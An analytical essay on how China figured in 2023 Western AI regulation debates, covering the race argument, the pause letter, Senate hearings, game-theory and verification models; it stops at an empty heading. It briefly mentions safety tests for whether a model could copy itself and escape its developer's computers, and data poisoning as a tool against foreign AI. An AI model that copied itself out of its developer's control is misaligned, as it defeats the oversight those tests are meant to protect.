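# China as an Argument in Western AI Policy Debates during 2023

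## The race argument and the debate it entered

The race argument is that the West should not regulate or pause artificial intelligence (AI), because doing so would let China take the lead. Executives, legislators and former officials in the United States and Europe made this argument repeatedly in 2023, when Western governments were considering rules for the most capable AI systems. Specialists on China answered that the argument rested on a mistaken picture of Chinese policy and technology. Other participants agreed that the West and China were rivals but saw this as a reason to regulate. The British government invited China to talks on AI risk.

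### The setting

On 30 November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that spread faster than any earlier technology product, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Both are generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Training and running them takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which depends on advanced chips.

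Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI counted 2,175 mentions of AI in legislative proceedings worldwide in 2023, up from 1,247 the year before. Mentions are a crude measure, since speeches for and against regulation count equally, but the increase is large. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills, up from 88 in 2022. The European Union reached a deal on its AI Act the same year, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. One of the more ambitious proposals was licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release models above a set threshold.

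The US Commerce Department had already announced export controls on 7 October 2022, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In the announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), officials accused China of using such technology to build weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. One of them, Thea Rozman Kendler, also cited China's wish to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In the debate that followed, the controls supported the race argument by confirming that the US government saw AI as a contest with China, but they also gave supporters of regulation grounds to think that China would lack the chips to exploit a Western delay.

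The 2030 date comes from a plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, issued in July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's three steps are to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. American speakers often quoted the last step. They said less about the State Council's admission that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. They also said less about its plan to regulate AI while pursuing the lead, which set a 2025 target for the first AI laws and for a capacity to assess the security of AI systems.

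### Earlier uses of the argument

Technology executives were warning about China well before ChatGPT, usually to fend off rules that had little to do with AI safety. On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, appeared at a Senate hearing after a leak of users' data, and a press photographer captured a page of his notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes the line he had prepared in case a senator asked about splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* reports that he told the same hearing he was open to government rules. His argument about China was directed at particular measures, including a break-up and strict consent requirements for facial recognition.

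Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, did more than anyone else to bring the argument into national security policy. In 2017 he predicted that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, according to the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such statements. He then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its fifteen members included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, as Axios reported in *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) when the commission approved its 750-page report in March 2021.

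The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its *Final Report* that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. The report's executive summary is mostly a request for money, talent and chips. The commission called for an annual doubling of non-defence AI research funding to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, a lead of at least two generations over China in microelectronics, and tighter export controls. The summary does not ask Congress to refrain from regulating AI companies. The commission also wanted Washington to seek a commitment from Russia and China that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to open talks with competitors on how AI affects stability in a crisis.

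Schmidt's own remarks went further than the commission's summary. In a 2021 interview, which the news site Protocol later quoted, Schmidt proposed waiting until something bad happened before working out how to regulate it, because rules would slow everybody down. "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation," Schmidt said. In conversation with CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, Schmidt called Europe's habit of leading with regulation "dangerous" in a contest between the United States and China. Schmidt objected specifically to the draft AI Act, reading it as barring AI from critical infrastructure unless the system could explain itself, which no system could then do. This objection is to one badly drafted clause and does not depend on competition with China.

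### From talking point to institution

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argued in *US-China AI Race* that the rhetoric had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into a position that government, military and industry bodies maintained together. When the national security commission closed in October 2021, for example, Schmidt and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, continued its goals through a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project's staff recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI, but the institute complained that they never clearly defined the phrase.

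The institute traced the argument through three fields:

- **Antitrust.** In September 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper describing a set of competition bills in the House of Representatives as threats to national security. Twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organisations that technology companies funded or were linked to.
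- **Privacy.** A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill in 2022 on the ground that the country was in a global race with China over AI. Such objections assumed that Chinese companies could use personal data freely, although Beijing had been writing data protection and data security laws for several years.
- **Industrial policy.** Rivalry with China helped to win public money for chips and AI research. The national security commission had itself warned that the concentration of AI in a few large firms threatened American competitiveness. The programmes that came after it, in the institute's view, were likely to rent computing power from those same firms.

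American companies were telling Congress that breaking them up would help Chinese rivals, but Chinese regulators were fining Alibaba and Tencent at the same time. The AI Now Institute cited these fines against the companies' argument, along with a July 2021 order in which Biden called for more competition at home in response to the rise of foreign monopolies.

The institute's evidence is strong on who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but weaker on whether they were wrong. A company can have a selfish reason for saying that a rule would help China and still be right. The data laws and the fines contradict the picture of a China without regulation, but they concern privacy and market power. In April 2023, Beijing had only just published a draft of its rules for generative AI, so it was unclear whether that picture was also wrong for generative AI.

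### The five premises

Most people who made the race argument compressed it into a sentence. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The rule or pause would slow Western developers.
2. China would not be slowed comparably.
3. China is close enough for the delay to cost the West its lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the harm the rule prevents.
5. No verifiable agreement could bind both sides.

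Each premise of the race argument can be true or false independently of the others. For example, China could be close behind or far behind whether or not it restrains its own developers. The argument fails if any premise is false, but that would not make the rule it opposes a good one.

Premise 1 is true by definition for a pause, but for other rules it depends on the drafting. American law in the 1970s limited cardholders' liability for credit card fraud, and the payment networks, which could no longer pass on their losses, turned to neural networks to detect fraud, one of the technology's first commercial uses. A requirement to report safety tests may be almost no burden to a large developer, while a licensing system with long queues could be a considerable one. The 2023 disputes between companies and lawmakers in Washington and Brussels were mainly about this premise.

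Speakers often conflated two questions in Premise 2: whether China would copy a Western rule, and whether it was already slowing its developers for its own reasons. Critics of the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause relied on the likelihood that China would not copy a Western rule. China's generative AI rules of 2023 are relevant to the second question.

Premise 3 is a matter of measurement, and together with the first two it reduces to a subtraction. Suppose a rule delays Western developers by *w* months and Chinese developers by *c* months, and the West starts *L* months ahead. China takes the lead only if *w* − *c* is greater than *L*. A six-month pause that China ignored completely would put China ahead only if the Western lead was shorter than six months. This is a simplification, because a country can be ahead in research and behind in chips, and a narrower lead may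 do damage before it disappears. But it shows why the size of the gap between Chinese and American models mattered so much, and why unstable estimates of it are a problem. In May 2024 Schmidt put the American lead at "two or three years", which Fortune (2024) reported as an eternity in Schmidt's terms. That November, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported, Schmidt told a Harvard audience that the United States was falling behind. Either the gap had closed by two years or more in six months, or at least one of the estimates was badly off.

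Premise 4 is as much a value judgement as a factual claim. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence defended it by asserting that advances in AI build on themselves and give the first mover large advantages. A critic at Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, replied that on this view, the only danger in AI is failing to be first, and that racing at top speed leaves no time to ask whether the race itself is creating dangers, as the nuclear arms race did. Those who cited China as a reason to regulate AI disputed this premise, and sometimes premise 1 as well.

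Premise 5 got the least attention. If both governments could agree to a limit and check that the other was keeping it, neither would have to choose between safety and its position in the race. Without checks, each would have reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. The dispute over inviting China to the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 concerned this premise, as did the wider disagreement over whether Beijing's talk of AI risk was sincere.

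A defender of the race argument can fairly object that policymakers have to act without certainty. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as statistically independent, should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance. But if Chinese dominance in AI would be a catastrophe, a one-in-three risk of bringing it about is reason enough to hold back from regulating. The objection has force, but the risk of not regulating needs an estimate too. Many of the people calling for rules in 2023 feared a catastrophe caused by the AI systems themselves, and uncertainty is no better a reason to ignore that risk.

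By the middle of 2023 some writers had begun to analyse the argument along these lines. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay from the AI governance newsletter Navigating AI Risks, considered how desirable regulation is, given its effect on innovation, and whether the United States was on course to keep its lead. On the first question, it argued that rules can steer innovation and build the trust that adoption requires, but granted that uniform rules for small and large models could stifle useful work. On the second, it argued that American firms were ahead and that export controls would keep them ahead. It also argued that China was not putting AI above all other goals, since Beijing's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies had wiped about $1 trillion off their market value. It added that the contest also depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, and that China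 had too few engineers able to manage it. The essay concluded that "regulate or compete" may be a false dilemma.

The essay is persuasive about 2023, but much of its case depends on premise 3 being false. It favours guardrails, even if they hinder innovation somewhat, because the lead seemed large enough to allow them. Anyone who accepted that reasoning would have to reconsider the conclusion whenever the lead narrowed. The essay also doesn't consider premise 5, since its section on diplomacy discusses American allies but not an agreement with Beijing.

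### Three uses of China

The race argument was only one of three arguments about China in 2023. People cited China as a reason not to regulate AI, as a reason to regulate it first, and as a possible partner in managing its risks. Biden's 2021 competition order was an early example of using China as a reason to regulate, since it treated domestic rules as a source of national strength. Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, tried to satisfy both sides of the regulation debate while preparing AI legislation that year, saying "we don't want to let China get ahead of us" and asking for safety and protection in the same sentence.

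The same person could use China in more than one of these ways. Schmidt, who in 2021 had cited China as a reason to put off regulation, wrote in a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that rivals "should explore limits on AI capabilities" even as they compete, and paired this proposal with a call to preserve American advantages. In April 2023, Schmidt opposed the six-month pause because it would benefit China, but said in an interview covered by Fortune (2023) that the worries behind it "could be understated". In 2025, Schmidt and two co-authors warned against a Manhattan Project-style push for superhuman AI and recommended deterrence, transparency and international cooperation (Fortune, 2025).

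## The pause letter and the reply that China would not stop

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, replied the same day that the United States should not stop unless China did.

### What the letter asked for

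The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to pause quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and work on less powerful systems could continue. The letter also called for lasting measures, including new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and tracking of large pools of compute. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

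The letter did not mention China or any other country. Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that in any case nobody "wins" by building an AI that may be uncontrollable.

The answer about time contradicts premise 3, but it works only for a short pause. The letter called for "at least" six months, and the institute conceded in the same FAQ that the governance work it wanted would take longer. If the pause had to last until that work was finished, nobody could say in advance whether it would outlast the American lead. The answer about uncontrollable AI contradicts premise 4. It works for a pause of any length, but only for people who already believe in the danger, and several of the letter's critics did not.

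The institute suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation in a training run. Such a limit restrains only developers who have already reached it, so a Chinese lab with a weaker model could have kept training up to GPT-4's level without breaking the pause. If China had respected the pause, the American lead would have narrowed but could not have reversed. The critics were mostly concerned that China would ignore the pause altogether.

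### The first objections

In Fox News' *Musk's push to halt AI development makes no sense*, Rounds, the senior Republican in the Senate's AI caucus, asked for evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was "going to do the same thing" and doubted that anyone could enforce a pause on rivals. He feared that the United States would end up "six months to a year" behind where it would otherwise have been. A six-month pause can directly cause at most six months of delay, so a year's delay would require stopped projects to be slow to restart. Representative Jay Obernolte, another Republican, also expected adversaries to carry on. But JD Vance, then a Republican senator, said he was inclined to agree with the technologists urging caution.

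The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published *The Sky Is Not Falling*, a statement by its director, Daniel Castro. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* names Cisco, eBay and Google among the centre's backers. Castro mentions China in only one clause, warning against "allowing China to gain an advantage". In the rest of the statement, he argues that the danger is imaginary and that the greater risk is deploying AI too slowly, in medicine for example. If he was right about that, a pause would have been a mistake even if China had no AI industry.

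Daniel Petre, a technology investor quoted in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese or the Russians would stop. A week after the letter, Eric Schmidt objected that a pause would help China. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause* (Prakash, 2023) reports that he wanted guardrails but expected a government response to be "clumsy" and preferred that companies write voluntary guidelines first. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" in which companies released systems they did not understand. This worry was close to the letter's complaint, but Schmidt trusted the companies to solve the problem among themselves.

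### The hearing of 19 April

Three weeks after the letter, the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on military uses of AI. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is a better guide to the objection than the press statements, because the same people had to say what they wanted instead of a pause. There were three witnesses:

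- Jason Matheny was president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and had served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.
- Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, a data analytics company. He had a commercial interest in the subject, and urged the Pentagon to spend at least 5 per cent of its budget on capabilities that would "terrify our adversaries".
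- Josh Lospinoso was chief executive of Shift5, a cybersecurity company.

Rounds said that "the greater risk is taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead". He asked whether those competitors would consider stopping, and what would happen if the United States slowed down and they did not. He added that the competitors seemed to have "considerably less announced concern" about the ethics of the technology.

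Matheny thought that a verifiable international agreement to pause would be "close to impossible", and he doubted that democracies would know how to use the time. But he had already told the subcommittee's chairman, Joe Manchin, that the country needed "a licensing regime". He proposed to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require security guarantees before those models were deployed. He also wanted companies to report large computing clusters and training runs to the government, and cloud providers to check who their customers were. He saw guardrails as a way for democracies to keep their lead, since allies were looking to Washington for guidance.

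Later in the hearing, Matheny said his worst fear was that someone would make cyber or biological weapons with a model stolen from the United States or built with American chips. "The strongest argument for a pause", he said, was that American labs needed to "get their cybersecurity together". This complicates the race argument, because if China can steal American models, it also gains from American advances, and going faster does little for the American lead. Spending a few months on security might have protected that lead better than spending them on training.

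Matheny also treated China's speed as something policy could change. He credited the October 2022 export controls with delaying China's access to advanced chips, and suggested research into slowing foreign AI with techniques such as data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. If such measures worked, they would undermine premise 2 without China's cooperation.

Sankar asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from the advantage passing to the adversary. He then cited the draft rules on generative AI that Beijing had published that month, under which models would have to reflect socialist values and could not encourage the overthrow of the state. He worried that models built under such constraints could become the world's standard, which supports premise 4 because it gives a reason to care who leads. But the rules also raise a doubt about premise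 2, because they would burden Chinese developers by making them control their models' output. Neither Sankar nor Rounds considered whether this would slow those developers down.

Lospinoso called a pause impracticable. He said adversaries would continue, and the United States would give up its leadership on norms and fall behind in military applications. He still told the senators there was "a need for regulation, unfortunately", because technical controls alone would not prevent misuse.

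| Speaker | Premises used against the pause | Rules the speaker favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | None specified |
| Castro | 2, 3 and 4 | None specified |
| Schmidt | 2 and 3 | Voluntary industry guidelines |
| Matheny | 5 | Licensing, reporting and security requirements |
| Sankar | 2, 3 and 4 | Rigorous testing; he would "welcome a regulatory approach" |
| Lospinoso | 2, 3 and 4 | Regulation against misuse |

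All three witnesses opposed the pause but accepted regulation. Matheny's licensing proposal was in some ways more demanding than the letter, since it would have had no end date. *U.S. senator says pausing AI development a risk to U.S*, TechTarget's news report on the hearing, led with the witnesses' opposition to a pause and mentioned that Matheny wanted federal rules, but left out licensing.

### What people in China thought of the letter

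Two Chinese research centres asked people in China about the letter within days of its release. One was the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, and the other belonged to the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 4 April, 566 people from most of China's provinces had filled in an anonymous online questionnaire. The results are in the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023):

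| Position on a six-month pause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Supported a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Supported a pause on all large-model research | 5.65% |
| Did not support a pause | 30.57% |
| Did not believe a pause would be effective | 29.51% |

These shares add up to about 93 per cent, and the researchers do not explain the remainder. Supporters of the two kinds of pause together outnumbered opponents by 33 per cent to 31.

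Respondents agreed much more about regulation. Some 91 per cent wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large AI model used in services to society. Among people who worked on large models, 46 per cent opposed the pause but 81 per cent supported the mandatory framework. Many respondents who rejected a pause argued, as people in Washington did, that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that development and governance should go together, and that a real stop was impossible. Supporters of a pause worried about opaque models, unemployment, loss of control and threats to human existence. Overall, 86 per cent of respondents expected large models to be good for society.

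The survey is weak evidence about Chinese opinion as a whole. The researchers do not describe any random sampling, and 85 per cent of the respondents had used products based on large models when these were new. The percentages reported for people who worked on large models are consistent with a group as small as 70. The survey is even weaker evidence about what Beijing would have done, because none of the respondents could have ordered a pause. It does count against the idea that Chinese researchers were indifferent to the dangers. A third of this informed sample favoured stopping, so anyone proposing a joint pause might at least have found people in China willing to discuss it.

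### When is racing the best choice?

The critics assumed that racing was China's best move, and therefore America's. Whether that is true depends on how each side values the possible outcomes. Game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically, set out these values in a table. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the West and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

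Racing is each side's best choice in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **West pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **West races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The West does better by racing whether China pauses (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, accepts this as a description of a nuclear arms race but not of the race to build AI.

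Now suppose that a race could produce an AI nobody controls, and that the winner would suffer from it as much as the loser. Winning alone becomes less attractive than a joint pause, so the 3s and 4s change places. The result is an assurance game:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **West pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **West races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The West should still race if China races, but if China pauses, the West should pause too, since it gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing. Two outcomes are now stable, a joint race and a joint pause, and both sides prefer the joint pause. Whether they reach it depends on what each expects the other to do.

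Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the technology's future, argued in Time in May 2023 that AI is not an arms race, because the winner "may be advanced AI itself". She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting because someone less careful might sprint first, but anyone's sprint could break the ice under everyone. Grace did not treat the analogy as conclusive, and she listed factors that the right choice depends on, including how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster.

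Her point holds even though companies and governments are visibly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. That other cities are hurrying doesn't show that hurrying is wise. But the argument is only as strong as the evidence of danger. In Grace's survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI as capable as humans. A government that shares this view is probably in the assurance game, while one that agrees with Castro is still in the prisoner's dilemma.

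### Cutting corners

Developers who don't pause can still choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this choice ten years before the letter. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone. A further variable, "enmity", measures how bad it is for a team when a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

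The model's equations give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when there are two teams with an enmity of 1, capability varies over the same range as safety, and the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If everybody's capability is public, the chance rises to 67 per cent, because a leader who sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 42 per cent. Adding teams raises them, to 80 and 83 per cent with five teams and an enmity of 1.

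Both sides of the 2023 debate could find support in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Supporters of the pause letter could say that hostility makes a race deadlier, so calling China an enemy in every speech about AI is itself dangerous. Their opponents could say that when capabilities are public, the leading team is more careful the further ahead it is, so a measure that shrinks the lead might make the leader more reckless. The model is too simple to settle the dispute, partly because its teams cannot agree to stop, though Armstrong and colleagues do suggest agreements as a way out. Its result about information also suggests that inspections could make the race worse if they show each side how close the other is without restraining either.

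### The problem of verification

If the assurance game is the right description, each side still has to decide whether it trusts the other enough to pause. Let *g* be what a side gains by keeping to a joint pause rather than breaking it, and *l* what it loses by pausing while the other races, compared with racing too. Pausing has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the other side is pausing is greater than *l* / (*l* + *g*). In the assurance table *g* and *l* are both 1, so each side needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If a joint pause were worth 10 instead of 4, *g* would be 7 and the threshold would fall to 12.5 per cent.

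Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this kind of reasoning against the claim that a pause needs near-perfect verification. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost all mental tasks. They argue that the more dangerous a race to build it would be, the more each side has to gain from restraint and the less certain it has to be that the other is holding back too.

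But the same formula can support Rounds. Someone who thinks it would be a catastrophe for the West to pause while China raced might value that outcome at −6 instead of 1. That makes *l* 8, and with *g* back at 1, the West would need to be 89 per cent sure that China was pausing. At that level, Matheny's doubts about verification are close to decisive. So two people can agree that a joint pause would be best for everyone and still disagree about whether to attempt one, because they differ on whether AI or China is the greater threat.

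A pause can also fail because one side is stronger than the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work at the Future of Life Institute, models a leader and a follower who each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing side wins. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that winning is worth 1, losing safely 0 and a catastrophe −2. If there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, the paper's formulas imply that the leader pauses and the follower races. The follower has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, so it accepts a risk that the leader won't. It joins a pause only if a catastrophe is worth less than about −3.6. This result matches the critics' fear that one side would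 pause while the other raced, and it can occur even when both sides agree on how bad a catastrophe would be.

Whether anyone could verify a pause is partly a technical question. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but not so much that they learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out arms control for AI in general, since civilian and military systems look alike and will be everywhere. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centres and identifiable chips. They concede that verification would get harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with much less compute.

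The pause proposed in 2023 would have required monitoring only a few developers, because few could train a model beyond GPT-4. But such models were also commercial products, so companies would have had ordinary business reasons to keep inspectors out. Matheny thought verification was "close to impossible", but this is best read as a judgement about the tools available in 2023. He also proposed research into controls built into AI chips that would block the training of large models without security safeguards. If such chips existed, they could help to enforce an international limit too.

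### The China objection in 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than the letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion.

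In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to make such a ban law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

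Unlike the 2023 letter, the bill has an answer to the China objection: the United States would adopt a policy of seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. That addresses premises 2 and 5, but only as an aim. In the sponsors' summary, the American ban and pause do not depend on any other country agreeing to stop. The sponsors also cannot say, as the institute did in 2023, that the delay is too short for China to catch up, because the ban is permanent and the pause has no fixed length. They have to rely on diplomacy and the argument that nobody wins with uncontrollable AI.

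## Companies, lawmakers and the cost of rules in Washington and Brussels

Unlike a pause, most rules legislators considered in 2023 would have let developers continue their work under certain conditions. The dispute was about how burdensome those conditions would be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, addressed it in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, and one phrase he used sounds like the race argument.

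### Altman's answer to Senator Welch

In his opening statement, transcribed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman said that government intervention would be "critical" and suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether developers should need a licence from an agency that could also revoke it, and Altman agreed. Graham then said that no scheme would work unless it dealt with China. Altman replied that some controls had to have global effect. He had already told Durbin that American power over the chip supply chain could help Washington set standards that other countries would have to adopt.

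Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Altman proposed these:

1. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence.
2. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
3. Independent experts would audit whether models met the standards.

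Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was by the compute used to train them, but that he preferred to use capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful systems than those of 2023.

Senator Peter Welch, who had already concluded that Congress needed an agency, asked Altman what perils to watch for. Altman first said that America had to continue to lead. Welch said he had more confidence in an American agency than in international discussions, and Altman thought there was a way to do both. When Welch asked again about the perils, Altman said that rules could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", or impose a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company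 could not. He wanted the pressure to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, not on startups or open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, agreed with Altman and raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. He feared rules that would keep out small companies and change nothing else. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who did not want a new agency, said that companies had to answer for the harm they were already causing, whether or not an agency was created. Welch then compared AI to nuclear reactors, which require a licence to build, and Altman called this "a great analogy".

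Altman's line about China was half of an answer about how an agency could go wrong, and moments later he endorsed licensing again. The line sounds like a reason not to regulate when quoted alone, but he was saying only that premise 1 would be true of a badly designed rule. He gave no estimate of the American lead.

Marcus said that research had to continue "to keep pace with our foreign rivals", but that a product should not reach 100 million people without outside review. A laboratory waiting for review could keep training its next model, so China would gain less from the delay than from a halt to research. The laboratory would still lose revenue and what it learns from its users.

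Like the witnesses at the Armed Services hearing in April, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, distinguished a pause from other rules. He opened by saying that safeguards "are not in opposition to innovation", and later rejected the pause letter's proposal because "we have adversaries that are moving ahead".

### Wang and Andreessen

Alexandr Wang spoke about China much more than Altman did. His company, Scale AI, organises workers who label data and rate answers to train other companies' models. Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer* (2023) reported that Wang warned in June 2023 that China had said it would "dominate AI in both the public and private sectors by 2030". His claim overstated the State Council's 2017 goal for China to become the main centre of AI innovation.

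On 18 July, Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that AI was "China's Apollo project" and that China was spending three times as much as the United States on developing AI tools, Time reported. In a written statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Wang said that China's military spending on AI in 2020 had been ten times America's "proportionally". If that means as a share of each military budget, the figure measures priority rather than the amount spent. If China's military budget were a third the size of America's, ten times the share would amount to a little over three times the spending. Wang also told the House subcommittee that China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020, but that count doesn't measure their quality. In the same testimony, Fox News reported, he gave several reasons why the United States still had the edge.

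Wang wanted the armed forces to use their data and adopt AI faster. That recommendation does not depend on premise 1, because a government could accept all of his figures, buy more AI for the Pentagon and still license frontier models. Wang helped the race argument mainly by making premises 3 and 4 seem urgent.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, applied the argument about China to regulation in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of about 7,000 words published in June 2023. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. He argued that AI was a machine without goals, no more likely to decide to kill people than a toaster. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that "China wins global AI dominance" and the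 West does not. Andreessen thought that China saw AI as a tool for authoritarian control of its population and meant to spread that use across the world. Fortune (2023) reported that he ended by calling for Western AI to achieve "absolute global dominance" and added, "We win, they lose."

This is premise 4 in its strongest form, and it depends heavily on the claim about toasters, since a Western victory would not protect against an AI that nobody controlled. But a machine does not have to be alive for people to fear losing control of it, because a system that pursues a badly specified objective effectively enough could do great harm without wanting anything.

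Andreessen also wanted open-source AI to spread without barriers, which is hard to reconcile with keeping ahead of China. Chinese developers can download an open American model as easily as anyone else, and Jason Matheny had told the Senate in April that the most capable models should not be freely shared. Andreessen's business partner has since replied in a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), arguing that keeping American models closed let Chinese developers such as DeepSeek capture open-source AI, and that American companies could never have kept their secrets. This is an investor's opinion, but it is at least consistent, because it treats the race as a contest over whose models the world uses.

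Andreessen spoke openly about how well the argument worked. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reported in July that these conversations changed once China came up.

### The commercial-interest objection

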